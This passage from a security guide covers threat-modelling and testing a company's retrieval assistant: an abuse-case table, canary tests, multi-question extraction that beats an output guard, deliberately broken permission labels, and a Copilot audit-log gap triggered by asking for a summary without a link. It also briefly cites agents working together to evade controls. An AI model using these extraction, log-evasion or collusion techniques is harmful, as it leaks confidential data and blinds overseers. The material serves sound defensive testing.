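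The company should insist on a guarantee when a single failure would do serious, irreversible harm and software can prevent that failure at a reasonable cost. The late filter in A3 meets both conditions. A control that only lowers the odds of failure is acceptable by itself when each failure does little harm and someone is likely to notice and correct it, as with the expenses deadline. Such a control is also useful as a second layer in case an assumption behind a guarantee is false.

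If the harm would be serious and no guarantee is available, the company has to accept the risk or drop the feature. The person who would be accountable for the harm should make that choice, so developers can't accept a risk on HR's behalf.

### The review of the company's assistant

AWS recommends at least one preventive and one detective control for each threat. The table shows only the main control because each library entry includes the others. The last column lists what the owner must produce before launch.

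| Entry | Applies? | Decision | Main control | Owner | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Revoked access | Yes | Change the design | Check each result with the document store | Index team | A removed reader gets nothing |
| A2 Restricted neighbour | Yes | Change the design | Filter inside the database, on every route | Index team | Retrieval records from each route |
| A3 Late filter | Yes | Change the design | Check permission before any model call | Developers | Recorded inputs to both models |
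| A4 Graph expansion | No, the software follows no links | Reopen if that changes | None | Developers | Configuration of the search |
| B1 Overshared document | Yes | Add a control | Keep sites out until their owners have reviewed them | Folder owners | Signed reviews |
| B2 Unnamed subject | No, wording never decides access | Reopen if that changes | None | Developers | Configuration of the filter |
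| B3 Unlabelled chunk | Yes, through missing ACLs | Add a control | Reject chunks that have no ACL | Index team | A chunk without an ACL stays hidden |
| C1 Combined facts | Yes | Accept | Decline to predict closures for any office | Executives | Signed acceptance with an end date |
| C2 Other recipients | Yes | Add a control | Use only what every recipient may read | Developers | Sources and recipients of test drafts |
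| C3 Changed behaviour | Yes | Add a control | One authoritative document for each rule | Developers, with HR | Correct answers to common policy questions |
| D1 Planted instruction | Yes | Add a control | Keep suppliers' text apart from confidential text, and block outside links and images | Developers | No data reaches a test server |
| D2 Planted false fact | Yes | Add a control | Answer payment questions from the supplier record | Finance | A false invoice changes no answer |
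| E1 Bulk copying | Yes | Add a control | Cap the different chunks each account retrieves | Developers | The cap stops a script but not honest users |
| E2 Document's presence | Yes | Refuse the feature | Keep complaints out of the index | HR | An inventory of the index |
| E3 Rebuilt text | Yes | Add a control | Encrypt embeddings and store the keys elsewhere | Index team | A search of the backups |

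*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed model for governing company AI systems, suggests a minimum record for each retrieval: the query, the asker's identity, the permission decision and its reason, and the identifiers and versions of the sources. With this record, the company can recheck A1 and A2 long after the review. Rechecking A3 also requires the models' inputs, because the record doesn't show whether a model received a chunk before the permission decision.

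**The design change** settles A1, A2 and A3 together. Under the proposal, the supplier's model would read D3, the closure plan, whenever an engineer's question came close to it. The new order is:

1. The database searches only chunks whose copied ACL admits the asker.
2. The assistant asks the document store whether this person may open each of the top 20 results now.
3. The supplier's model reorders the results that pass.

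Checking 20 results for each of 50,000 questions a day takes a million checks, or about 35 a second over an eight-hour day. The index team can reduce the load by sending checks in batches or by reusing each reply for one minute, although reuse would let a person who has just lost access keep it for up to another minute.

The supplier can still receive the plan after the change. When an executive asks about Leeds, D3 passes every check and goes to the supplier's model. The company must either trust the supplier with its most sensitive files or run the reordering model itself. The group chooses the second option.

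**The accepted risk** is C1, in which the assistant infers the closure from three harmless notices. On the invented figures used earlier, postponing the desk notice would cut the inferred probability of closure from 56 to 30 per cent, but staff need to know where to sit. Permissions can't prevent the inference, so the executives accept the risk until they announce the closure in May. They record who signed the decision and that a fourth notice about Leeds would reopen it.

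**The refused feature** is the advice for managers, which would let a manager test whether someone has complained about him. Removing names from the complaints wouldn't stop him, and strong differential privacy would remove much of the detail that makes past cases useful. When nobody can defend a feature without unacceptable harm, Microsoft treats that as a reason to rethink it. HR will write general guidance for the assistant to use instead. Managers will lose advice drawn from real cases, but discouraging staff from complaining would do more harm.

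Each decision that requires work then becomes a ticket in the owner's usual system. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed seven members of a development team about methods for modelling threats to AI systems. The team members mainly asked for templates, short training sessions, links to their tickets and clear ownership. They had read a report on the methods but had not used them, so their answers describe what they expect to need.

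### Do catalogues improve threat modelling?

The best direct evidence comes from an experiment by Labunets and colleagues. Fifteen aviation professionals spent two days analysing a plan to run airport control towers remotely. Some had a catalogue of threats and controls, and others had none. Independent specialists scored the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

| Participants | Catalogue | Number | Score for threats | Score for controls |
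|---|---|---|---|---|
| With security knowledge | Yes | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| With security knowledge | No | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Without security knowledge | Yes | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The catalogue made a large and statistically significant difference to people who already knew something about security, but the comparison included only nine people, so the true effect could be much smaller. The bottom row suggests that a catalogue does not replace security knowledge, which is why the review needs a specialist. Labunets and colleagues observed that experts use a catalogue to check for omissions, whereas novices rely on it to supply the answers.

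The experiment also compared a catalogue of 32 aviation threats with a general one of 621 threats and about 2,500 pages. Students produced work of similar quality with either, but found the short one more useful. Professionals liked the short catalogue's direct links from threats to controls. One person saw colleagues get lost in the long catalogue and return to the same two or three items. A library of 15 entries, each with its own controls, avoids that problem.

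Labunets and colleagues cite a less encouraging study, in which designers who used a collection of security patterns (standard solutions to common problems) did not produce more secure software designs.

In controlled studies of STRIDE, a list of six threat categories, novices got a lot wrong even with this simple aid. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) gave 45 master's students, mostly in pairs, about two hours to find threats to a home monitoring system. Some teams examined each element of the system diagram, and others each interaction between elements.

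| | Element by element | Interaction by interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct share of listed threats | 40% | 43% |
| Correct threats an hour | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Correct share in the original study | 62% | 58% |

The replication found no significant difference between the two variants, but it was too small to show that they are equally good. Neither study had a group that worked without STRIDE, so neither measured whether the list helps. Both studies show that a company shouldn't hand beginners a checklist and rely on the result.

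### Threat models drafted by language models

A language model can draft a list of threats in minutes. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared their own tool, which uses GPT-5 and retrieves text from threat catalogues, with Microsoft's rule-based tool. They gave both tools diagrams and descriptions of two deliberately insecure applications with 70 known flaws. The best results from the GPT-5 tool covered 65 of the flaws. Microsoft's tool covered 39 and missed all 10 flaws in an AI customer support feature.

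The best result for the larger application combined two runs, which together covered 58 of its 63 flaws. A single run with only the diagram covered 46. Adamov and colleagues didn't count suggested threats that matched no known flaw, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored 100 per cent, even though a reviewer would have to read them all.

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) reached a less favourable conclusion after comparing 56 threat models from six tools with lists by human novices and experts. The tools did especially badly on the threats that experts had found. The two results are compatible, because applications built for security training tend to contain well-known flaws, while experts are most valuable for finding unusual ones.

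*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were too small and inconsistent for reliable threat modelling. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and current models would probably do better in all of these tests.

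Models also seem to rate risks less severely than people do. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated cybersecurity risks an average of 1.66 lower than human experts did. The experts may have been too cautious, but a company that let a model rank its abuse cases might rank serious ones too low.

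A model can be useful for suggesting further threats after the group has made its own list, since a poor suggestion takes a minute to reject. It shouldn't be used to make the final decision that an entry doesn't apply, because a mistake could remove a serious case before anyone has thought about it.

### How a library fails

Box-ticking is the most obvious failure. In Mbaka and Tuma's experiment, at least one team using each variant listed many threat categories without a description or an assumption, despite repeated warnings. One team submitted 70 threats, of which 7 were correct. Company teams under pressure to launch have an even stronger reason to fill in the form quickly. To prevent this, each answer should include a reason that names part of the system. Unlike a tick, a statement such as "A4 doesn't apply because the software follows no links" gives a reviewer something to check.

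A library can also lead people to overlook what it omits. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat modelling methods designed for AI to a system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports, then compared the findings with OWASP's 2025 list. Nine of the list's ten categories were relevant, and all three methods missed the same five: supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage and misinformation. The study covered only one system, and matching findings to categories required judgement, but the shared gaps suggest that adding a second catalogue of the same kind may help little.

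The 15 entries don't cover a compromised model or software library, or a flood of questions that makes the assistant unavailable, so the group still needs a broader list such as STRIDE or OWASP's. They also omit the case of the executive whose permitted question sends the closure plan to an outside supplier. The closest entry, A3, covers only people who aren't allowed to read the plan. The group could find the executive's case only by asking who else would receive the text, which is why it holds the open discussion before consulting the abuse-case library. The group should then add the case as a new entry.

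The third failure is copying entries without their preconditions. Suppose the sister firm copies the line from the company's review that marks A4 as not applicable. If the sister firm's assistant follows links through a knowledge graph, the firm has dismissed a case that applies to it. Copying can also waste money, for example if a team builds faster permission updates for a system that already checks every document live.

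In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti list three qualities of a useful description. It should identify the design flaw and propose a remedy, explain why the threat matters, and fit the system under review. A copied entry can have the first two qualities without fitting the new system. The sister firm can reuse the entries and the questions, but it has to answer the questions for its own design and decide for itself which risks to accept.

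## Testing the built system and updating the library

At the design review, each owner agreed to produce evidence before launch, such as a record of what each model received. Once the developers have built the assistant, testers can gather that evidence by trying to carry out the abuse cases. An entry's test field only outlines the test, so the testers have to turn it into a procedure that gives the same result whoever runs it.

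### Choosing a canary

Most of the library's tests put a canary in a restricted dummy document. *ContextLeak* (2025) measures how much private text a model reveals from its context. It uses three kinds of canary: 64 random hexadecimal digits, a false statement such as "The sun rises in the west", and a string of 16 rare word fragments.

Even 12 random hexadecimal digits have about 281 trillion possible values, so a match is practically never a coincidence, but a model has little reason to repeat them. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) uses this to detect extraction. Its canaries are random strings unrelated to the task, so they are left out of ordinary answers and appear only when someone makes the model reproduce its sources. These canaries suit E1, in which an engineer copies reports word for word. In A2, though, the model could tell an engineer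 everything about the closure plan and leave out the code at the end.

A false fact survives paraphrase and translation, but a reference code is easier to detect with software. The tester can put both in every chunk, for example: "The Quernby depot will repaint its doors in October. Reference 7f3a09c2d41e." The depot is invented, so the fact can't have come from the model's training data. The tester can use the code to confirm that the chunk reached the context, and the fact to check whether the answer disclosed it.

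Software can search the contexts for the code, but answers need more careful checking. Moon and colleagues use a different matching rule for each type of detail, so that "$1,000" and "1000" count as the same amount. Liu and colleagues found that exact matching detected only 52 per cent of the answers in which human readers found protected content. A person should therefore read at least a sample of the answers that the software passes.

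### One question from two accounts

In the basic test, the tester asks the same question from two accounts that differ only in the permission under test. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) checks whether a provider trains its models on users' private documents, and its steps also work here. The auditor creates the accounts, uploads the canary documents, writes questions that match them and confirms that the search retrieves the documents.

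Testers are most likely to skip confirming that the search retrieved the relevant text, and without that check a system can pass because its search is poor. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether personal assistants reveal their owner's protected facts to the wrong people. With keyword search, the record containing the fact fell outside the top 10 results for 76.7 per cent of the 73 forbidden questions, so failed searches were the main reason the assistants didn't reveal the facts. Similarly, Moon and colleagues found that models disclosed fewer private details from scanned documents, apparently because they misread the images.

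With an executive and an engineer, the test has four possible results:

| Canary in the executive's context | Canary in the engineer's context | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Pass |
| Yes | Yes | Fail |
| No | No | Void, because the search never found the document |
| No | Yes | Fail, and the system may have confused the two accounts |

If the executive asks first, the test also checks whether the system reuses the cached answer for the engineer. Sending many questions from both accounts at once can reveal a database connection that still carries the previous user's identity.

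Testers need to run the same test between tenants in both directions. Redfox Cybersecurity's *Testing multi-tenant AI applications for data leakage*, a guide from a consultancy that sells such tests, recommends planting a different canary in each of two tenants and trying to retrieve each one from the other tenant. It also warns that these leaks often appear on only some runs.

The tester should record the context as well as the answer, because either can mislead alone. A clean answer may hide a retrieved chunk that the model happened not to mention, and an answer may match the attacker's target even when the attack failed. *MutMem* (2026) ran a version of the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions, and three answers matched what the attacker wanted. However, the search had passed no planted passage to the model, and two answers had matched without any attack. Scoring only the answers would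 have given the attack a 3 per cent success rate.

### Other wordings and languages

Rewording a question changes which chunks the search returns, so testing several wordings can expose more failures in a filter that checks only the ACL, even though the wording can't affect the filter's decision on a given chunk. Tests of controls that inspect the question or the answer need much wider variation, including other languages.

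Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, tested a defence in which a model screened questions and a pattern filter removed personal details from answers. The documents were in English and the questions in five languages. With only the answer filter on, personal details in free text leaked most often when the questions were in English, contrary to the common assumption that other languages make an attack easier.

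Liu and colleagues report that the screening model reversed the pattern. It removed the leaks for English, Chinese and German questions, but 7.5 per cent remained for Arabic and 17.5 per cent for Swahili. A team that tested only in English would have approved the screening model. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did all the translating, screening and answering, so the differences between languages may not hold for other systems.

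The Leeds company should test in every language its staff use, using questions written by native speakers, because machine translation tends to produce tidier sentences than people do.

### Follow-up questions

An employee who gets an unhelpful reply will ask again, but researchers seldom test for this. Liu and colleagues audited 118 papers on protecting RAG. In 51 of them the attacker could ask only one question, and in only 11 could the attacker adapt each question to the previous replies. Sixteen papers considered an authorised user. Even so, 108 of the 118 reported that their defence improved protection.

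Only 21 papers (17.8 per cent) had a main result that measured whether text reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. The share is low partly because 47 of the papers deal with poisoning, attribution and similar problems, and have no particular reason to measure disclosure. Without them it is 30 per cent. Too few papers tested adaptive attackers, and that is harder to justify.

Liu and colleagues then ran their own test on 192 documents, half from Wikipedia and half scientific papers. People wrote three factual questions about each document, which the attacker never saw, and the score was the share of those facts that the attacker recovered. An output guard blanked out any run of eight tokens that matched a protected document, even if the spacing or punctuation differed. The attacker was a program that read each reply, including refusals and blanked passages, before choosing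 its next question. These are the results for the main model, Qwen3-8B:

| Protection | Questions allowed | Documents copied for 20 tokens or more | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Output guard | 1 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Output guard | 2 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Output guard | 3 | 0% | 48.3% |
| Output guard and permission filter | 3 | 0% | 22.5% |

The guard stopped all the copying but did little to protect the facts. Nearly all of the rise came with the third question, so a test that ended after two would have missed it. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, the rate followed the same pattern, rising from 0.8 per cent after one question to 31.7 per cent after three.

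In the bottom row, the permission filter correctly let some of the documents through because the attacker was allowed to ask about them, though not to quote them.

The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. They come from 40 documents, so the 48.3 per cent figure could be anywhere between about 37 and 61 per cent. The models in the study have at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model is likely to have. Some of the answers may also have been in their training data, since the attacker recovered 63 per cent of the facts from Wikipedia but 24 per cent of those from scientific papers. The guard did better in a separate comparison judged by human readers. It cut the share of answers that revealed substantial content from 33 per cent to zero for Qwen3-8B, but only from 67 to 39 per cent for Phi-4-14B. Each of those figures is based on 18 answers.

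A company can copy the method cheaply by giving a tester, or a model acting as one, an engineer's account and ten questions to find out what is happening at the Quernby depot. The tester should score the whole conversation. When Liu and colleagues' attacker asked for a document in four pieces, a guard that checked each answer separately let through 2.6 to 7.7 per cent of the copying it was meant to stop, while a guard that kept track of earlier answers stopped all of it.

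### Breaking the labels on purpose

Tests usually run on cleaner data than real indexes contain. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by damaging one in eight of their permission labels and testing four small models (two versions of Qwen, plus Phi-3.5 and Mistral-7B).

| State of the labels | Forbidden documents the filter admitted | Forbidden documents copied for 20 tokens or more | Answer quality on ordinary questions (F1) |
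|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0% | 0% | 0.250–0.369 |
| Some missing, filter admits the document | 12.5% | 9.4–12.5% | 0.252–0.369 |
| Some missing, filter withholds the document | 0% | 0% | 0.226–0.349 |
| Some wrong | 12.5% | 0–12.5% | 0.241–0.350 |

The filter that failed open admitted exactly the share of forbidden documents that had lost their labels, and the models copied from most of those documents. Failing closed prevented this and lowered answer quality by about 0.02. Failing closed can't catch a label that is present but wrong, so the index team also has to compare its copies with the document store.

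Testers can damage a label before the system cuts documents into chunks or after retrieval has returned the text. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026), which tests RAG systems by altering their documents, makes the same distinction. Changing the retrieved text is faster because nobody has to rebuild the index, but it is less realistic. Testing B3 requires changing the document before it is cut, because the software may lose the label during cutting.

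Deliberately breaking the permission rule also shows whether the tests can detect the fault. Liu did this for a personal assistant, for example by leaving one viewer out of the check. If every test still passes, the tests are too weak.

### A full test for B1

In abuse case B1, an engineer's vague question returns minutes that someone saved in the wrong folder. The filter works correctly, so the test has to examine how the company finds misfiled documents. Testers plant a document that all staff can open. Real employees may come across it, so the secret it contains should be dull, such as a detail about a depot's doors. The secret doesn't need to be alarming because the search depends on the text's similarity to the question.

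1. Create a plan that only executives may read, containing the sentence about the Quernby doors and a code. Create two pages of minutes that all staff may read, which quote the sentence and carry a different code.
2. Index both documents by the normal route and wait for the system to copy their permissions.
3. As an executive, ask what is happening to the doors at Quernby, and confirm that the plan's code is in the context.
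4. As an engineer, ask, "Anything I should know about Quernby?" The minutes' code should be in the context and the plan's should not. If the minutes are missing, the test is void. If the plan is there, stop and investigate A2.
5. Run the detection search, which uses restricted chunks as queries. Fail if the minutes aren't among the first 20 documents that it lists for review.
6. Replace the quotation with a paraphrase and run the search again. Then put the original quotation in a ten-page document and run it once more. Record these results separately, because they show how far anyone can rely on the search.
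7. Restrict the minutes to facilities managers. Ask the engineer's question again after 15 minutes, and fail if the minutes' code reaches the context.
8. As an engineer, ask 20 vague questions about real teams. Ask the owner of every document retrieved whether all staff should be able to read it. Fail if any owner says no.
9. Delete both dummy documents and confirm that neither code remains in the index.

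With three chunks for each question, the owners have at most 60 documents to check in step 8. If they approve all 60, the company has some reassurance, but it might overestimate how much.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of a leak and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

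(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The true rate could therefore still be 5 per cent after sixty clean documents, or 0.3 per cent after a thousand clean queries. For an assistant that answers 50,000 questions a day, 0.3 per cent would mean 150 leaks daily.

The bound also shows how easily a faulty system can pass. If the true leak rate is 0.2 per cent, the chance of running 1,000 queries without a leak is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5 per cent. Budigi and Sirigiri measured that rate before they added row-level security, so even their unprotected system would have had about a one-in-seven chance of passing.

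*MutMem* handles this well, reporting no planted passages in 100 searches and an upper bound of 3.70 per cent, calculated with a slightly more cautious formula. Most researchers don't give such a bound. Liu and colleagues had serious concerns about the treatment of uncertainty in 72 of the 118 papers they reviewed. Those 72 gave single figures with no margin of error.

The formula is also valid only if the test questions resemble the real ones and each trial is independent. Asking one question 1,000 times doesn't meet the second condition. If the search returns the same chunks each time, the tester has tested the model 1,000 times but the search only once.

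Showing that the leak rate is below one in a million would take three million trials without a leak. The permission filter can be tested much more easily.

### Checking the rule directly

The filter gives a person access to a document if she belongs to at least one group on the document's ACL. The company has four groups, so a person can belong to any of 16 combinations of them, including none, and an ACL can list any of the same 16, which makes 256 pairs. The filter should refuse access for the 81 pairs with no group in common and allow it for the other 175.

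A program can try all 256 pairs in less than a second. If every decision is right, the rule is right for every employee and document that uses those groups, including any the company adds later. The filter doesn't use the question, so the result holds for any wording in any language, which no number of sample questions could establish. Testing the 16 pairs with an empty ACL also checks that the filter withholds a chunk whose permissions are missing.

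The check covers only the rule. The assistant still has to apply it on every route, with the right identity and an accurate ACL, before any model reads the chunk. Paired tests on each route and a daily comparison with the document store look for failures to do this, though both can miss some. C1, in which the model combines harmless notices, has no rule to check, so the company can only sample the assistant's answers and report the 3/n bound.

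The sensible order is to check rules exhaustively wherever code makes the decision, and to save the sample questions for what the model does.

### Logs that don't leak

Testers can inspect a context only if the system records it, and investigators need the same record after an incident. But a log of every context would store another copy of the closure plan each time an executive asked about Leeds.

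Microsoft's audit records for Copilot mostly avoid this by storing references. According to Microsoft, a record lists the files that Copilot used, with their identifiers, their sensitivity labels and any policy that blocked access. It identifies the user's message and the reply by number and leaves out their text. Splunk, which sells log analysis software, explains in *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* that administrators, or an attacker who took over an administrator's account, could otherwise read everyone's conversations.

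References can leak information too. Microsoft's records include each file's name, and a support engineer could learn about a closure from the name "Plan to close the Leeds office" without opening the file. The company's log should keep only the minimum record that Sure suggests, which includes each source's identifier and version but not its name. The software can then look up the name only for readers who are allowed to open the document. If the document store keeps old versions, an investigator with the right permissions can rebuild the context later.

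Some tests need the exact text, so the company can keep full contexts in a separate encrypted store for 14 days and let someone open a context only if that person has permission to read every chunk in it.

Logs need testing as well. In July 2025 Zack Korman found that if he asked Copilot to summarise a file and not link to it, the audit log did not show that Copilot had read the file. As he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he found the flaw by accident, when he was trying to trigger log entries for a product his company was developing and noticed that some were missing. An employee about to join a competitor could have used the same request to read files without the audit log recording it.

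Korman says Microsoft rated the flaw "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August and told him it had no plans to inform customers. His company sells security products, but *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), from Office 365 for IT Pros, also reports the gap and the fix. A customer who searched the log for suspicious reading before the fix could have found nothing and wrongly concluded that there had been none.

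The paired test can cover this with almost no extra work. Each time the executive's question retrieves the canary document, the log should record the retrieval. The tester then repeats the question with a request not to link to the source, and fails the log if the record is missing.

Canaries can also stay in the live index as alarms. OWASP's *Input threats* lists access to a canary "with no legitimate path" among the signs that AI agents may be working together to evade controls. Canaries are just as useful for detecting suspicious access by people, because nobody at the company has a reason to retrieve a dummy document after the tests.

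### Turning an incident into an entry

Suppose the launch goes well, but in March an engineer starts typing "When will" into the assistant and it suggests "When will we tell staff that Leeds is closing?"

The log shows that the system retrieved no chunk of D3, the closure plan, for her. The developers had recently added a feature that suggests similar questions from other users, and it showed her one that an executive had asked the day before. Every canary test passed because the canaries were all in documents, while the secret was in the executive's question.

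The company saves the log before it expires, switches the feature off and checks the library for a matching case. It finds none, so it adds a new one. The new case belongs in group A because a similarity search returned restricted text to someone not authorised to read it. If an existing case had matched, the team would have needed to find out why its test had passed.

The team writes the test before the fix and runs it on a copy of the faulty system. The test must fail there, because one that passes would not have caught the incident.

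| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A5, Another user's question shown as a suggestion |
| Preconditions | The system stores questions and shows them to people who did not ask them |
| Actor and permissions | An engineer who may read D1, D2 and D6. She cannot write to the index, and sees her own answers and the suggestions. She needs no skill and no hostile intent |
| Trigger | She types "When will" |
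| Path through the pipeline | An executive's question enters the store of suggestions without an ACL (point of failure); the search matches it to her typing; the assistant displays it |
| Harm | Staff in Leeds learn of the closure before the company has decided how to tell them |
| Controls | Prevent: suggest only questions that the company has written. Limit: delete stored questions after 14 days. Detect: search the suggestions daily for the names of secret projects |
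| Test | From an executive's account, ask a question that contains a canary. From the same account, type its first words and confirm that the suggestion appears. Type them from an engineer's account, and fail if the canary appears. The confirmation applies only while the feature uses other people's questions |
| Evidence | One incident at the company, with log records |
| Owner | The team that develops the assistant |
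| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the assistant starts to show users any other stored text |

Public incident records rarely contain this much detail. The AI Incident Database classes Korman's discovery as an unintentional privacy and security problem that arose after deployment. Those labels help researchers count incidents, but a tester needs to know that the trigger was a request for a summary without a link.

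### Repeating tests and retiring entries

After the fix, the company adds the new test to its regression tests, which it repeats to catch later changes that bring back old faults. Checks of the permission rule take seconds and need no language model, so developers can run them after every code change. Tests that score answers require more resources, but they should run whenever the company changes the model, its instructions or a component that alters the context.

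Zhang and colleagues' results are a good reason to repeat the tests when the model changes. One of their attacks retrieved a similar range of Enron emails whichever model answered, between 83 and 87 per cent of the maximum its questions could return. But o4-mini repeated retrieved text for 32 per cent of the questions, GPT-5.1 for 85 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash for 89 per cent. Replacing o4-mini with Gemini 3 Flash would have nearly tripled the share of questions that leaked text, with no change to the index.

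Programmers often rerun a failed test and carry on if it passes, which can hide leaks that happen only sometimes. If a system leaks on 2 per cent of runs, a test of 10 runs fails 18 per cent of the time. If one retry is allowed, the test blocks a release only 3 per cent of the time. A single failure in a leak test should therefore count until someone has explained it.

An entry should leave the active library when its preconditions no longer hold for any of the company's systems. If the developers remove suggestions altogether, they can retire A5 and keep a simple check that the feature is still off. A long run of passed tests is a poor reason to retire an entry, since the control may be the only thing preventing the leak. Two entries with the same owner, fix and test can be merged.

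A retired entry stays on file with the date it was retired, the reason, and the change that would bring it back. Its identifier is not reused, so that someone who finds "A5" in an old review doesn't look it up and find a different case.
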